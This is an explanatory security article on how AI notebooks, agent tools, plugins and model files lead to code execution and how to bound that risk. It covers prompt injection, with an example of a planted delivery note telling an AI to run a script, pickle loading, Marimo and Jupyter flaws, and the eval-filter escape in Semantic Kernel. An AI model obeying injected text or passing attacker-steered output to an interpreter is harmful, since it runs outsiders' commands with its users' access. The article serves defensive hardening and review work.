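# Code execution risks in AI notebooks, agent tools and plugins, and how to bound them

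## What counts as running code in an AI environment

In computer security, code execution means running an attacker's chosen instructions on someone else's computer. When the attacker does this across a network, or by sending content that the machine processes, it is usually called remote code execution (RCE). AI work gives attackers many openings for this because so much of it consists of running code. Data scientists run code in notebooks, developers run it in command-line shells, and agents now run it too. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model specifies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July edition (MITRE, 2026) sorts attackers' methods into sixteen tactics, each a purpose such as stealing credentials or avoiding detection, and lists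 execution fifth.

### One request to an agent

For example, an analyst might ask an agent on a work laptop to find out why last night's import of customer orders failed. The software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the analyst's request into one long text. The model reads this text and responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here, the function runs shell commands, and the argument is a command that prints the last hundred lines of the import log. The tool call is only text, so nothing on the laptop has changed yet.

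The surrounding software then parses the call and checks it against any rules the analyst or the company has set. It may refuse the call, ask the analyst for approval, or pass the command to the shell, the program that has the operating system carry out typed commands. The shell runs the command with the analyst's permissions. The software appends the output to the text, and the model reads the full text again. The next few calls might open a Python script, change a line in it, and run it. The loop stops when the model writes an answer without a tool call.

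The analyst chooses the task and the tools, and may also approve individual commands. The model picks each next call. But only the software can allow or block a command, and it does so by rules that a tester can read and try out. These rules apply whatever the model has just read, whereas an instruction telling the model to be careful is just more text for it to process.

An interpreter is a program that turns text into actions. Shells, Python and the JavaScript engine in a browser are all interpreters. In a notebook, a document that mixes prose with cells of code, the interpreter is called the kernel (a different thing from the kernel of an operating system). It runs the cells and holds their variables, with the permissions of the account that started it. An attack on a notebook can work without an AI model. Anyone who can get a line of code to the kernel can do whatever that account can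 do, which is why flaws in the notebook program Marimo mattered.

Plugins are installable packages that give agents further abilities. They may contain instructions, scripts, commands or tool servers. A tool server is a program that provides tools to an agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A plugin can therefore add both text for the model to read and programs for the machine to run, and an attacker can use either.

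### Why data can act as an instruction

Suppose a customer wrote a message in an order's delivery notes telling any AI system reading the file to download a certain script and run it, and the message was copied into the import log. The analyst would see a strange delivery note, but the model receives the message in the same stream of text as the analyst's request and may respond to it with a tool call.

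This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads for a task, as it is here, and direct when the attacker enters the text as a user. MITRE also lists a triggered form, in which the text stays in the victim's environment until a user action or event causes an agent to read it.

Database designers fixed a similar weakness by letting programs send commands and values separately, so that the database never reads a customer's name as part of a command. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. They receive instructions, questions, web pages and tool results as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the same network processes all of them. Developers put markers around the parts and train models to give some parts more authority than others. This makes attacks fail more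 often, but models only learn to keep the parts separate and nothing enforces it, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

A report from the US standards agency NIST, quoted by Willison (2024) in *6th January 2024*, said there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for protecting models against adversarial prompting. NIST opened a new draft edition for comment on 9 November 2026. Its summary, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), says the draft includes methods for mitigating attacks and "managing the consequences". It is also sensible for anyone securing an agent to assume that some injected text will get through and to examine what it could trigger.

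### The Execution tactic in ATLAS

MITRE defines Execution as techniques that "result in adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system". The July 2026 release lists six techniques under Execution, one with four variants.

| Technique | What happens | Entry created | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Execution | A person loads or runs something unsafe | May 2021 | Realized |
| User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts | The unsafe item is a model file or something bundled with it | May 2021 | Realized |
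| User Execution: Malicious Package | The person imports a harmful software package | March 2025 | Realized |
| User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool | The person's agent invokes a tool that an attacker has altered | January 2026 | Realized |
| User Execution: Malicious Link | The person clicks a link that leads to code running | January 2026 | Demonstrated |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | The attacker runs commands through a shell, Python or the like | February 2023 | Demonstrated |
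| LLM Prompt Injection | Crafted text makes a model act against its instructions | October 2023 | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | The attacker uses an agent's tools through the agent | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Clickbait | A web page lures a browsing agent into clicking, or into copying and running code | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Deploy AI Agent | The attacker launches an agent inside the victim's environment | January 2026 | Realized |

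The last column shows how strong the evidence for each technique is, using three grades introduced in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The grades don't measure how likely or how damaging an attack is, and they are sometimes inconsistent. MITRE grades AI Agent Tool Invocation as only "Demonstrated", but grades data destruction through AI agent tool invocation, listed under another tactic, as "Realized", though an attacker can hardly have done the second without the first. Indirect prompt injection is likewise graded "Demonstrated", while its parent technique is graded "Realized". A security team that set its priorities by this column would rank some of the agent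 risks too low.

Older incident reports call AI Agent Tool Invocation "LLM Plugin Compromise", a name that MITRE's September 2025 release notes record as changed. The new name is better because "compromise" suggests a broken or hijacked plugin, whereas the technique works with properly functioning tools. The attacker gains influence over an agent that has permission to use them. The same release added the first large group of entries about agents. Zenity, the security company that worked on them with MITRE, counts fourteen.

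The catalogue has kept lagging behind practice. Its entries for poisoned tools and malicious links date from 30 January 2026. Ten days later, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Sundar wrote that such systems "introduce new exploit execution paths". In the example from the malicious-link entry, an agent that does not check which website a connection comes from accepts connections from any site, so a single click can give a hostile page access to the agent.

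The July release was still the latest edition of ATLAS in early December 2026. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to its section on enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Anyone classifying an incident now has reason to check both catalogues.

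### When the attacker supplies only words

The definition does not quite fit the list. ATLAS defines the tactic by code running, but a prompt injection may contain only ordinary sentences. If the model has no tools, those sentences change its answer, but none of the attacker's code runs. Even when the model has tools, the attack may not involve a program supplied by the attacker. One of the 2023 cases on which MITRE based its early entries for generative AI was a privacy leak in ChatGPT's plugins, in which a malicious website read through a plugin could take control of the chat session and steal the conversation history.

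MITRE has widened the gap by revising User Execution without changing the definition of the tactic, which has stayed the same since April 2025. The text of User Execution, as amended on 31 July 2026, lists "host code execution or malicious AI behavior" as the possible result. Under the revised text, an unsafe model file need not exploit a software flaw. For example, a file in the popular GGUF format can contain both the model's weights and the template that assembles the text the model will read. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions to later requests.

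MITRE's grouping can help investigators trace an attack. In the analyst's example, the planted sentence determined which command reached the shell, as a script would, and an investigator who looked only for malicious programs would miss where the attack began. The strict definition is more useful for judging a particular system. It treats prompt injection as a cause of execution, which happens at the shell, the kernel or the line of a program that evaluates text as code (as in the flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's library for building agents). Practically every agent is open to prompt injection, so an assessor needs to know whether text from the model can reach an interpreter, and with whose permissions.

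Tool calls also vary in how much an attacker can do by controlling their arguments. An email tool takes an address and a message, so an attacker who controls them can send mail. A shell tool runs the program it is given as an argument, so an attacker who controls that argument effectively controls the account the tool runs under.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) among the ten main risks of agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who introduced the list on 9 December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attribute this risk to "natural-language execution paths" and cite a remote code execution flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the category covers agents that generate or execute unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". The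 list has separate categories for misuse of legitimate tools and for compromised plugins and other supply-chain components, although one incident can belong to all three.

OWASP's summary doesn't mention an attacker, so its category includes an agent that mistakenly writes a destructive command and runs it unreviewed on a machine full of credentials. ATLAS's tactic excludes this case. The defense against mistakes and attacks is much the same, because isolating the shell limits the damage from either.

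### How a model file can run code

Serialisation means writing an object from a program's memory into a file so that a program can rebuild it later. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, stores a list of steps that are carried out when the file is loaded, such as putting a value on a stack, looking up a function by name, and calling it with those values. A normal model file calls functions that create arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that runs a system command. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, with the permissions of whoever loaded it. Testing the model afterwards may reveal nothing, because a model with embedded malware may, as MITRE notes, "still operate as expected". PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent this, but a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, allowed files to bypass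 it in versions up to and including 2.5.1. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw. Formats such as safetensors avoid the problem because they hold only numbers and a description of their layout, with no steps to carry out.

### Routes to execution

Each route below lets input that an outsider can influence reach an interpreter. The identity column shows how much an attacker gains, and the last column lists the decision, by a person or a program, that comes early enough to prevent the attack. Deploy AI Agent is left out because an attacker who can launch an agent in the victim's environment already has a foothold there.

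| Route | Untrusted input | Interpreter | Identity it runs under | Decision that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Cells in a notebook file, or a request to the notebook server | The notebook's kernel | The account that started the kernel | The user's choice to run the file; the server's check on who may connect |
| Model file | Steps stored in a pickle file | Python's pickle loader | The account that loads the model | The choice of file format and source before loading |
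| Software package | Code that runs on installation or import | Python, JavaScript or the installer's shell | The account that installs or imports it | Review of the package and its exact version before installation |
| Agent with a shell | Text in a log, document, web page or tool result | The shell | The account running the agent, unless a sandbox narrows it | The software's check on each command before it runs |
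| Application that evaluates model output | Text that shapes the model's answer | The language the application is written in | The application's service account | The developer's choice never to evaluate that text as code |
| Poisoned tool or plugin | The tool's own code, or instructions in its description | The tool server's runtime, or the agent's other tools | The user's account for a local tool; the operator's for a remote one, plus any access the user has granted | Approval of the tool, and of every later update |
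| Malicious link | A web page that connects to an agent on the visitor's machine | Whatever tools the agent can call | The account running the agent | The agent software's check on where a connection comes from |
| Clickbait for a browsing agent | Buttons and text on a web page | A terminal on the user's desktop | The logged-in user | The choice to give the agent a terminal; approval before pasted code runs |

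## Securing notebook servers and notebook files

A notebook has three parts: a page in the browser, a server, and a kernel that runs the code. Jupyter, the open-source project behind the most widely used notebook software, calls the server a "communication hub" because the page, the kernel and the notebook file on disk have no direct link to one another. When a user runs a cell, the page sends the code to the server over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either end can send messages at any time. The server passes the code to the kernel, and the output comes back the same way. The kernel uses several channels, such as one for requests and one for output, which the server merges into the one WebSocket, according to Jupyter's protocol documentation.

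The server also handles saving, and writes the notebook to disk as JSON. The file holds the code, the prose, some metadata and the output of the last run. When a user opens a stranger's notebook, the browser displays the saved output before the user runs any of the code, and the application may read the metadata as settings.

According to Jupyter's server documentation, access to the server "means access to running arbitrary code". The server therefore creates a random token at startup and requires it from every client, which can send it in a request header, in the web address or through the login form. Setting a password turns the token off by default, so scripts that relied on the token stop working.

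An attacker who steals the token can read all the files, change them or create new ones, run code in the kernels, and open terminals, according to *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9*, an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. Nizry, in *More than just data*, a study of Jupyter software by the code-analysis company Sonar, adds that the server by default accepts requests from other websites if they carry the token. A notebook address that contains the token is therefore as sensitive as a password, but people paste such addresses into chats much more readily than they do passwords.

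### How Jupyter decides whether to trust saved output

Saved output can contain HTML and JavaScript. If the browser ran someone else's JavaScript when the user opened a notebook, the script could use the user's logged-in page to send code to the kernel. Jupyter therefore trusts output only if the current user generated it. It sanitises all other HTML to remove anything that could run code, and it never runs untrusted JavaScript. HTML and JavaScript in prose cells are never trusted, even if the current user wrote them.

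The software uses a signature to decide whether to trust a notebook's saved output. When a user runs and saves a notebook, the server computes a signature from a digest of the file's contents and a secret key, and stores it in a database that only this user can write to. When someone opens a notebook, the server computes the signature again and trusts all the saved output if it finds a match. A colleague's notebook fails this test even if it is harmless, because the matching signature is in the colleague's database. The user can override the result with the Trust Notebook menu item or a command.

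Jupyter's trust system controls only what the browser displays. When a user runs a cell, the code can do anything the user's account can do, so running a cell in an untrusted notebook can still delete a home directory. Choosing Trust Notebook on a stranger's file, perhaps to make an interactive chart appear, is close to running the stranger's code.

An outsider may reach a notebook server, or a legitimate user may open a file that runs code on its own. These risks need separate defenses, such as a firewall for the server and careful reading of files, because neither defense protects against the other risk.

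### An exposed server: Marimo in April 2026

Attackers were exploiting exposed Jupyter servers well before agents became common. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), which draws on experience at US supercomputing centres, sorts the attacks into ransomware, data theft, abuse of misconfigured servers, and theft of computing time to mine cryptocurrency. It also reports that monitoring was weak, because Jupyter's encrypted traffic used a fast-changing protocol that was hard to follow even with Zeek, a leading network monitor, and its logs served mostly to track usability and performance problems.

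The best-documented recent case is CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in Marimo, a newer notebook program that stores notebooks as plain Python files. Marimo has a built-in terminal, which the browser reaches through a separate address on the server, or endpoint. The main notebook endpoint required visitors to log in before connecting, but the terminal endpoint gave a shell to any visitor who connected, as long as the server was in edit mode and the operating system supported terminals.

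Marimo had a general login layer in front of its endpoints. OSV's *Marimo*, which reproduces the advisory, explains why it didn't help. The layer marked visitors without a valid token as unauthenticated but relied on each endpoint to reject them, and the developers had left that check out of one endpoint. Turning authentication on therefore didn't protect that endpoint, and in default Docker deployments the attacker's commands ran as root, the account with full control of the system. The advisory's suggested fixes included a single check covering all WebSocket endpoints and a terminal that is off by default. Either would have made the missing check much less serious.

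*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes how quickly an attacker exploited the vulnerability. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up honeypots (decoy machines for observing attackers) with several cloud providers. The decoys ran a vulnerable version of Marimo and returned believable fake credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud, to anyone who read the `.env` file, where applications commonly keep their secrets.

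| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April, 21:50 | Marimo's maintainers publish the advisory |
| 9 April, 07:31 | An attacker connects, runs a script to confirm that commands work, and leaves after nine seconds |
| 07:33 | The attacker returns and looks around by hand |
| 07:43 to 07:45 | The attacker reads the `.env` file, tries the other files in the folder and searches for SSH keys |
| 08:57 to 09:04 | The attacker comes back, reads the `.env` file again and checks the command history |

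Sysdig reported that the first exploitation came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. It also reported a credential theft in under three minutes, but that figure covers only the session that began at 07:43. The theft came about thirteen minutes after the first connection, which is still very little time for anyone to notice.

Sysdig saw one attacker at one address, and another 125 addresses only scanned the honeypots. The honeypots went up after the advisory came out, so Sysdig could not have seen earlier attacks, and the first one may have come less than 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working exploits, but it judged this attacker's exploration to be manual, and an attack that consists of opening one connection hardly requires AI. Sysdig reports that no public attack code existed at the time. However, the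 advisory text that OSV published in June contains a short working script, and if the April original had it too, the attacker had almost nothing to build.

The flaw had no CVE number when Sysdig wrote its report, so organisations that scan only for numbered flaws would have missed it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April and set 7 May as the deadline for action, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026). Attackers had been using the flaw for two weeks when CISA listed it.

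The vulnerability affects all marimo versions before 0.23.0, although Sysdig and the prose of the advisory give only 0.20.4 and earlier. Anyone who relied on that lower number and stayed on 0.21 or 0.22 left the terminal open. The formal version range in OSV's entry covers everything before 0.23.0 and lists releases from 0.21.0 to 0.22.5 individually. A second entry in the same database, OSV's *marimo Affected by Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026), gives the same range, and the notice from marimo's developers lists versions up to and including 0.22.5. The lower number probably comes from the release the finder tested, since the demonstration in the advisory installs 0.20.4.

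### What attackers did with the access

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, reported 662 exploit events on Sysdig's honeypots from 11 to 14 April. One operator produced 195 of these events in a little over three hours, so there were fewer separate attacks than events. The events came from 11 source addresses according to Clark's text, or 12 according to the timeline.

Attackers most often searched the environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) for keys and passwords. The busiest attacker tried more than fifteen ways of making the decoy open a connection back to a machine they controlled. When none worked, they took a database address and password from the environment variables and logged in to a decoy PostgreSQL database. Another attacker used a password from the `.env` file to copy the contents of a Redis data store. One only confirmed that commands ran,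 by making the decoy look up a domain name whose lookups are logged. Another installed a backdoor from a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whose name resembled that of the VS Code editor. A scanner for malicious models would have missed this backdoor because no model was involved.

On 10 May Sysdig observed an intrusion where the attacker exploited the same flaw and then used an AI agent to carry out the remaining steps. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine, used them to fetch an SSH private key from Amazon's secrets store, and logged in to a second server with that key. From there the attacker copied an entire internal database in under two minutes. In most of these cases the attackers broke into the notebook to get the credentials they could reach from it.

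### Files that act before anyone runs a cell

In August, a flaw in marimo again defeated the sensible precaution of reading the cells of a stranger's notebook before running any. The Python standard PEP 723 lets a script include a block of metadata, such as a list of the packages it requires. Marimo also read settings from this block and merged them into the session's configuration. The settings could include MCP tool servers, and an application starts a local tool server by running a command. VulnCheck's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* explains that an attacker could put any command there, and marimo would run it when the user opened the notebook in edit mode, before any cell had run (CVE-2026-75149).

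Marimo released the fix in version 0.23.15 on 23 July, before the details became public. According to the security vendor GajShield, Marimo now treats notebook metadata as attacker-controlled and filters it through an allowlist. A notebook can no longer set tool servers, AI services, code completion, secrets or server behaviour. This is better than blocking suspicious commands because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The fix also closed a related flaw, CVE-2026-67618, which let a notebook redirect the user's AI requests to an attacker's server, exposing the user's OpenAI key. GajShield's account, from late August, mentions no known exploitation of CVE-2026-75149. Teams that had updated only to 0.23.0 after the April attacks were still vulnerable to both flaws.

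JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, had a different weakness, CVE-2026-42557. Its command linker lets a button trigger one of the application's own commands. The sanitiser allowed the two attributes that make this work, and the click handler didn't check whether a button belonged to JupyterLab itself or to a notebook's saved output. According to OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026), an attacker could save a notebook containing a button that looked like an ordinary control. The button appeared as soon as the file opened, with no kernel running.

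One click could run code in an available kernel or delete files. The user would see the code run and might stop it in time, but a deletion could go unnoticed. An attacker could also gain access to the terminal, but only in Chromium-based browsers and only if the user clicked several buttons in a particular order and granted clipboard access. A companion flaw, CVE-2026-40171, meant one click could leak the access token to the attacker. In these cases the signature check correctly marked the notebook as untrusted, but the sanitiser then failed to block content that contained no JavaScript.

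Jupyter's *Security releases* announced fixes for both in JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6, which also have a setting to turn off the command linker. But JupyterLab 4.5.7 is no longer safe, because Jupyter later released versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 with fixes for two more high-severity flaws. In one, described in GitLab's advisory, opening a crafted image in a new browser tab could lead to code running on the server. The other involved `overrides.json`, the settings file that administrators can use to turn off the command linker. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) warns that an attacker who could write to a shared settings folder could plant a copy of this file that ran code with each user's access. Only administrators should be able to write to that folder, whichever JupyterLab version is installed.

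The third route worked even when the notebook itself was harmless. On Windows, Jupyter's export tool, nbconvert, used the drawing program Inkscape to convert SVG images when it turned a notebook into a PDF. It searched for Inkscape by name, and Windows includes the current folder in such searches by default. An attacker could therefore place a script with Inkscape's name beside a notebook that contained SVG output, and the script would run when someone exported the notebook from that folder. These conditions are narrow, but a shared project folder or a downloaded archive could easily meet them.

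Imperva, the security company that found the flaw, describes it in Security Boulevard's *Code Execution in Jupyter Notebook Exports*. Jupyter's developers reproduced the flaw within four days of Imperva's report in June 2025 but then stopped replying, and Imperva published its account in December, when no fix was available. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53000* now lists versions up to 7.16.6 as vulnerable and 7.17.0 as patched.

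### Desktop applications and editor plugins

Some people use a notebook server through a desktop application or code editor, and Sonar found serious flaws in two of these programs. In JupyterLab Desktop, Nizry found that the application inserted the address of a remote server into its own window without sanitizing it. A malicious address could therefore carry a script that changed the options the application used to launch its notebook server. The application pasted those options into a command line, so connecting to a malicious address was enough to run an attacker's commands.

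The other flaw in JupyterLab Desktop, CVE-2025-59842, was in how it handled links inside mathematical formulas. Links in an untrusted notebook normally open in a separate window that has no access to the notebook's own. Links in formulas did not, so clicking one loaded the attacker's page in the notebook's window. The page could then get the address of the user's local server, including its token, from the application. The attacker could use the token to upload a notebook, mark it as trusted and run it.

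PyCharm, a JetBrains code editor, runs a small web server in the background that refuses sensitive requests from unknown websites. But its page for displaying notebooks would connect to any Jupyter server named in the web address, including an attacker's. That server could supply the code for an interactive control, such as a slider, and the code then ran as if it came from the trusted local page. The damage depended on what else the user had installed. In Sonar's worst case, CVE-2026-25847, the user had a plugin for controlling the editor remotely, and visiting a malicious website with a notebook tab open was enough to let the attacker run commands.

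JetBrains fixed its flaw in PyCharm 2025.3.2. Nizry reported that the first JupyterLab Desktop flaw would never be fixed, because the maintainers had announced an end to security updates, and advised users to switch to something else. Jupyter has since patched both Desktop flaws in JupyterLab Desktop 4.6.2-1, released after a two-year gap. Old copies are worth updating or removing, because a forgotten one may still be the default program for opening notebook files.

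### Hardening steps, in order, and what they cost

Jupyter Server accepts connections only from its own machine (localhost) by default, as NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* points out. Users change this setting to reach their notebooks from elsewhere, and may let in everyone else too. It is safer to leave the server on localhost and connect through an SSH tunnel or a private network. This is less convenient, because each user needs an account on that machine or network, and a colleague can't simply open a link. Localhost also isn't a complete barrier, since the PyCharm flaw worked through a web page in the user's own browser.

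The server's token or password should stay on, as should Jupyter's protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website submits requests through a browser that is already logged in. If other people must reach the server, it should sit behind a reverse proxy with its own login. A reverse proxy is a server that receives every connection first and passes on only the permitted ones. Such a proxy would have kept strangers out of Marimo's terminal, which Marimo's own token did not protect. However, somebody has to run and update the proxy and configure it to handle WebSockets, and users may have to log in twice.

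Each person should have a separate server. Jupyter's developers intended JupyterLab for one user and offer JupyterHub for groups. NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's own AI systems by attacking them, found that an attacker with enough access can attach to a colleague's running kernel. The attacker can then change variables or replace imported libraries with malicious copies, so the colleague's next results come partly from the attacker's code. Separate logins achieve little if every kernel runs under the same account, so each user should have an unprivileged account or a container (an isolated environment that shares the machine's operating system). No notebook should run as root. Separate servers use more memory, often while sitting idle, and they make more work for administrators and make live sessions less convenient to share.

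The next step is to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen session by replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire within hours and reach only the data the notebook uses. Expiry works well against people who collect keys to sell or use later, but it would not have saved the database in the May intrusion, which the attacker emptied within minutes of getting in. Narrow permissions matter more than expiry. Blocking outgoing internet traffic is also useful, but it would not have kept Clark's busiest attacker out of a database on the internal network. Long jobs fail when a credential expires unless something renews it. Teams also tend to underestimate the work of finding out what access each notebook needs.

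Patching is essential but too slow to rely on alone. Attackers had stolen the decoy's keys before nine in the morning, London time, on the day after the Marimo advisory. Updating means restarting kernels, which loses the variables in memory, and checking that extensions still work. Finding all the copies can take longer than updating them, because users install notebook software inside project environments that software inventories often miss. The table gives the minimum fixed versions for the flaws in this section, but the newest stable release is a better target.

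| Software | Flaw | What sets it off | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo | CVE-2026-39987 | An outsider connects to the terminal endpoint | 0.23.0 |
| Marimo | CVE-2026-75149 | A user opens a notebook in edit mode | 0.23.15 |
| Marimo | CVE-2026-67618 | A user opens a notebook and makes an AI request | 0.23.15 |
| JupyterLab and Notebook | CVE-2026-42557 and CVE-2026-40171 | A user clicks a disguised control | JupyterLab 4.5.7, Notebook 7.5.6 |
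| JupyterLab | CVE-2026-73417 | A user imports a crafted settings file, or an attacker plants one | 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |
| JupyterLab | Image viewer flaw, GHSA-gx64-gj6p-pc4c | A user opens a crafted image in a new tab | 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |
| nbconvert on Windows | CVE-2025-53000 | A user exports to PDF from a folder with a planted script | 7.17.0 |
| JupyterLab Desktop | The two flaws Sonar reported | A user connects to a malicious address or clicks a link | 4.6.2-1 |
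| PyCharm | CVE-2026-25847 | A user visits a malicious website | 2025.3.2 |

If a Windows machine can't get the new nbconvert yet, an administrator can set the environment variable `NoDefaultCurrentDirectoryInExePath` to remove the current folder from the search for executables. Python versions before 3.12 ignore this variable. For the first Marimo flaw, Sysdig's stopgap was to block the terminal endpoint or disable the terminal, but neither measure protects against the later Marimo flaws. Anyone who ran an exposed Marimo server before updating should also replace all credentials the notebook could read, because an attacker may already have copied them.

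Finally, users should open unknown notebooks in a disposable environment, meaning a container or virtual machine that they delete afterwards. It should contain no credentials, have no link to the user's home folder, and have only the network access that the task requires. Users should also export notebooks there, since the nbconvert flaw shows that exporting carries risk too. Reading the file as plain text beforehand can reveal an odd metadata block in a Marimo notebook, but a Jupyter file with large saved outputs is nearly unreadable as plain text. Each disposable environment takes time to start and needs its packages installed again. A harder problem arises when the notebook is useless without real data, because users then copy the data in and expose it to a file they don't trust.

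### What a jupysec audit covers

Checking all this by hand is tedious because there are a dozen possible configuration files. In 2023, NVIDIA's red team released jupysec, a script that automates part of the work by comparing a Jupyter environment with almost 100 rules. It is also available as a JupyterLab extension. The rules cover risky settings, such as a server that listens beyond localhost or has its cross-site request forgery protection switched off, and traces an intruder might leave. In NVIDIA's example, jupysec flagged a Python script in a profile's startup folder, where it runs every time JupyterLab starts with that profile.

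For each finding, jupysec reports the file and the offending line, with an explanation of the risk and a recommended repair. It cannot determine what the code is meant to do, so a person has to read a startup script to find out whether it connects the user to a data store or sends the data to an attacker. Users also have to make the repairs themselves, since an automatic change would probably break something.

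A clean result means that no rule matched when the audit ran. jupysec keeps no record of earlier runs, so its report does not show a setting that somebody loosened for a week and then restored. It also checks only configuration. The Marimo server in April could have given strangers a shell even with authentication on and every setting correct, because the flaw was in the program's own code. Auditing the server's settings also does not check notebooks that colleagues send later.

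The extension is also less reliable when someone suspects a break-in, because the Jupyter server under inspection runs the rules itself. An intruder who already controls the account could change the rules or the report. Running the script from a separate, trusted copy against the configuration files reduces this risk. To check whether strangers can get in, an administrator can try to connect from another computer without a token, and should try the terminal as well as the notebook page.

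## Finding where model output reaches an interpreter

A notebook's terminal is an obvious place to run code, but an application built on a language model may have an interpreter where no user would suspect one, such as behind a hotel search or a calculator. Reviewers find these places by source-to-sink tracing, which follows data from sources, where untrusted data enters the program, to sinks, where that data can do harm, such as a call that evaluates text as code. The application has a flaw if data from a source can reach a sink without passing a check that makes it safe.

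Starting at the sinks is usually quickest because there are fewer of them to follow. In a Python application, the reviewer searches for `eval` and `exec`, which run text as Python, and for functions that start other programs, fill in templates, query databases, open files or fetch web addresses. The reviewer then traces each sink's input back through assignments and function calls to its origin. Text the developers wrote into the program is harmless here. If the input came from a network request or a model's answer, the reviewer reads every check along the way and works out what could still get through.

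### Why a model's answer counts as untrusted

An outsider's text can steer a model's answer even when the person asking is honest, as with the delivery note in the analyst's import log. The answer still looks like internal data because it comes from a service the company pays for, in a format the developers specified, and often at an employee's request. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions from a database of job postings. A planted record makes it tell job seekers that there are no postings. If the chatbot passed its model's answers to an interpreter, a similar record could cause the attacker's code to run when a job seeker asks a question.

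Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that in most such attacks, the model carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe. They tested seven models in an application that fetches web addresses, and the models differed substantially in how easily an attacker could misuse them. A reviewer therefore shouldn't count a model's refusal as a check, because the refusal may disappear when the company switches models.

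The sinks are familiar from decades of web security. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) describes a tracing tool built on the idea that only the source has changed. The tool looks for 236 dangerous functions, most of them long known, but it starts from a collection of 97 programming interfaces through which an application can receive a model's answer. The weakness is listed as CWE-1426 in the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, which helps when filing a finding.

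### LangChain's maths and program chains

The first well-known cases came from LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. Models in early 2023 were poor at arithmetic but could write simple code, so LangChain's LLMMathChain had the model turn a maths question into Python, ran the code and returned the result. PALChain did much the same for word problems. Anyone who could put a question to either chain could instead ask for other Python code, and the chain would run what the model wrote.

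These flaws became CVE-2023-29374 and CVE-2023-36258. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) cites records that rate the severity of both at 9.8 out of 10. Both are easy to trace because the user's question is the source, `exec` is the sink, and nothing in between limited what the model could write. The developers had treated the code as if their own program had written it, because that program had requested it.

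### How a hotel search ran code in Semantic Kernel

CVE-2026-26030, in the Python version of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, is harder to spot because the feature has no apparent need to run code. In May 2026 Microsoft explained the flaw with a small hotel-finding agent. The agent kept its hotels in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which holds records in the computer's memory and finds those closest in meaning to a query. A normal search went like this:

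1. The user asks for hotels in Paris.
2. The model responds with a call to the search tool, giving "Paris" as the argument `city`.
3. Semantic Kernel prepares a filter to narrow down the records. It pastes the argument between quotation marks into a line of Python, which becomes `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`.
4. Semantic Kernel checks this line and hands it to `eval`, which turns it into a working function.
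5. The function picks out the Paris hotels, and the search ranks them by meaning.

The mistake is in the third step. If the argument contains a quotation mark, the quoted text ends early and Python parses the rest as code. Nothing requires the value of `city` to be a place name, so an attacker who can influence what the model writes there can write part of the program.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and added three protections. A validator parsed the line into a syntax tree (an outline of the code's structure) and rejected anything other than a lambda (a single-expression function). It also searched the tree for dangerous names, such as `eval` and `exec`. Finally, the line ran without access to Python's built-in functions, such as the one that opens files.

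None of the three safeguards stopped Microsoft's researchers. A lambda can contain almost any expression, so they put the attack inside one. The list of dangerous names lacked several that the attack used, including the method that loads a module and the one that runs a system command. Removing the built-in functions didn't help, because the attack started from an ordinary Python object and went through the class hierarchy to reach the machinery that imports modules. The validator also checked names written after a dot but not the same names in square brackets, though the researchers didn't need this gap. A single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

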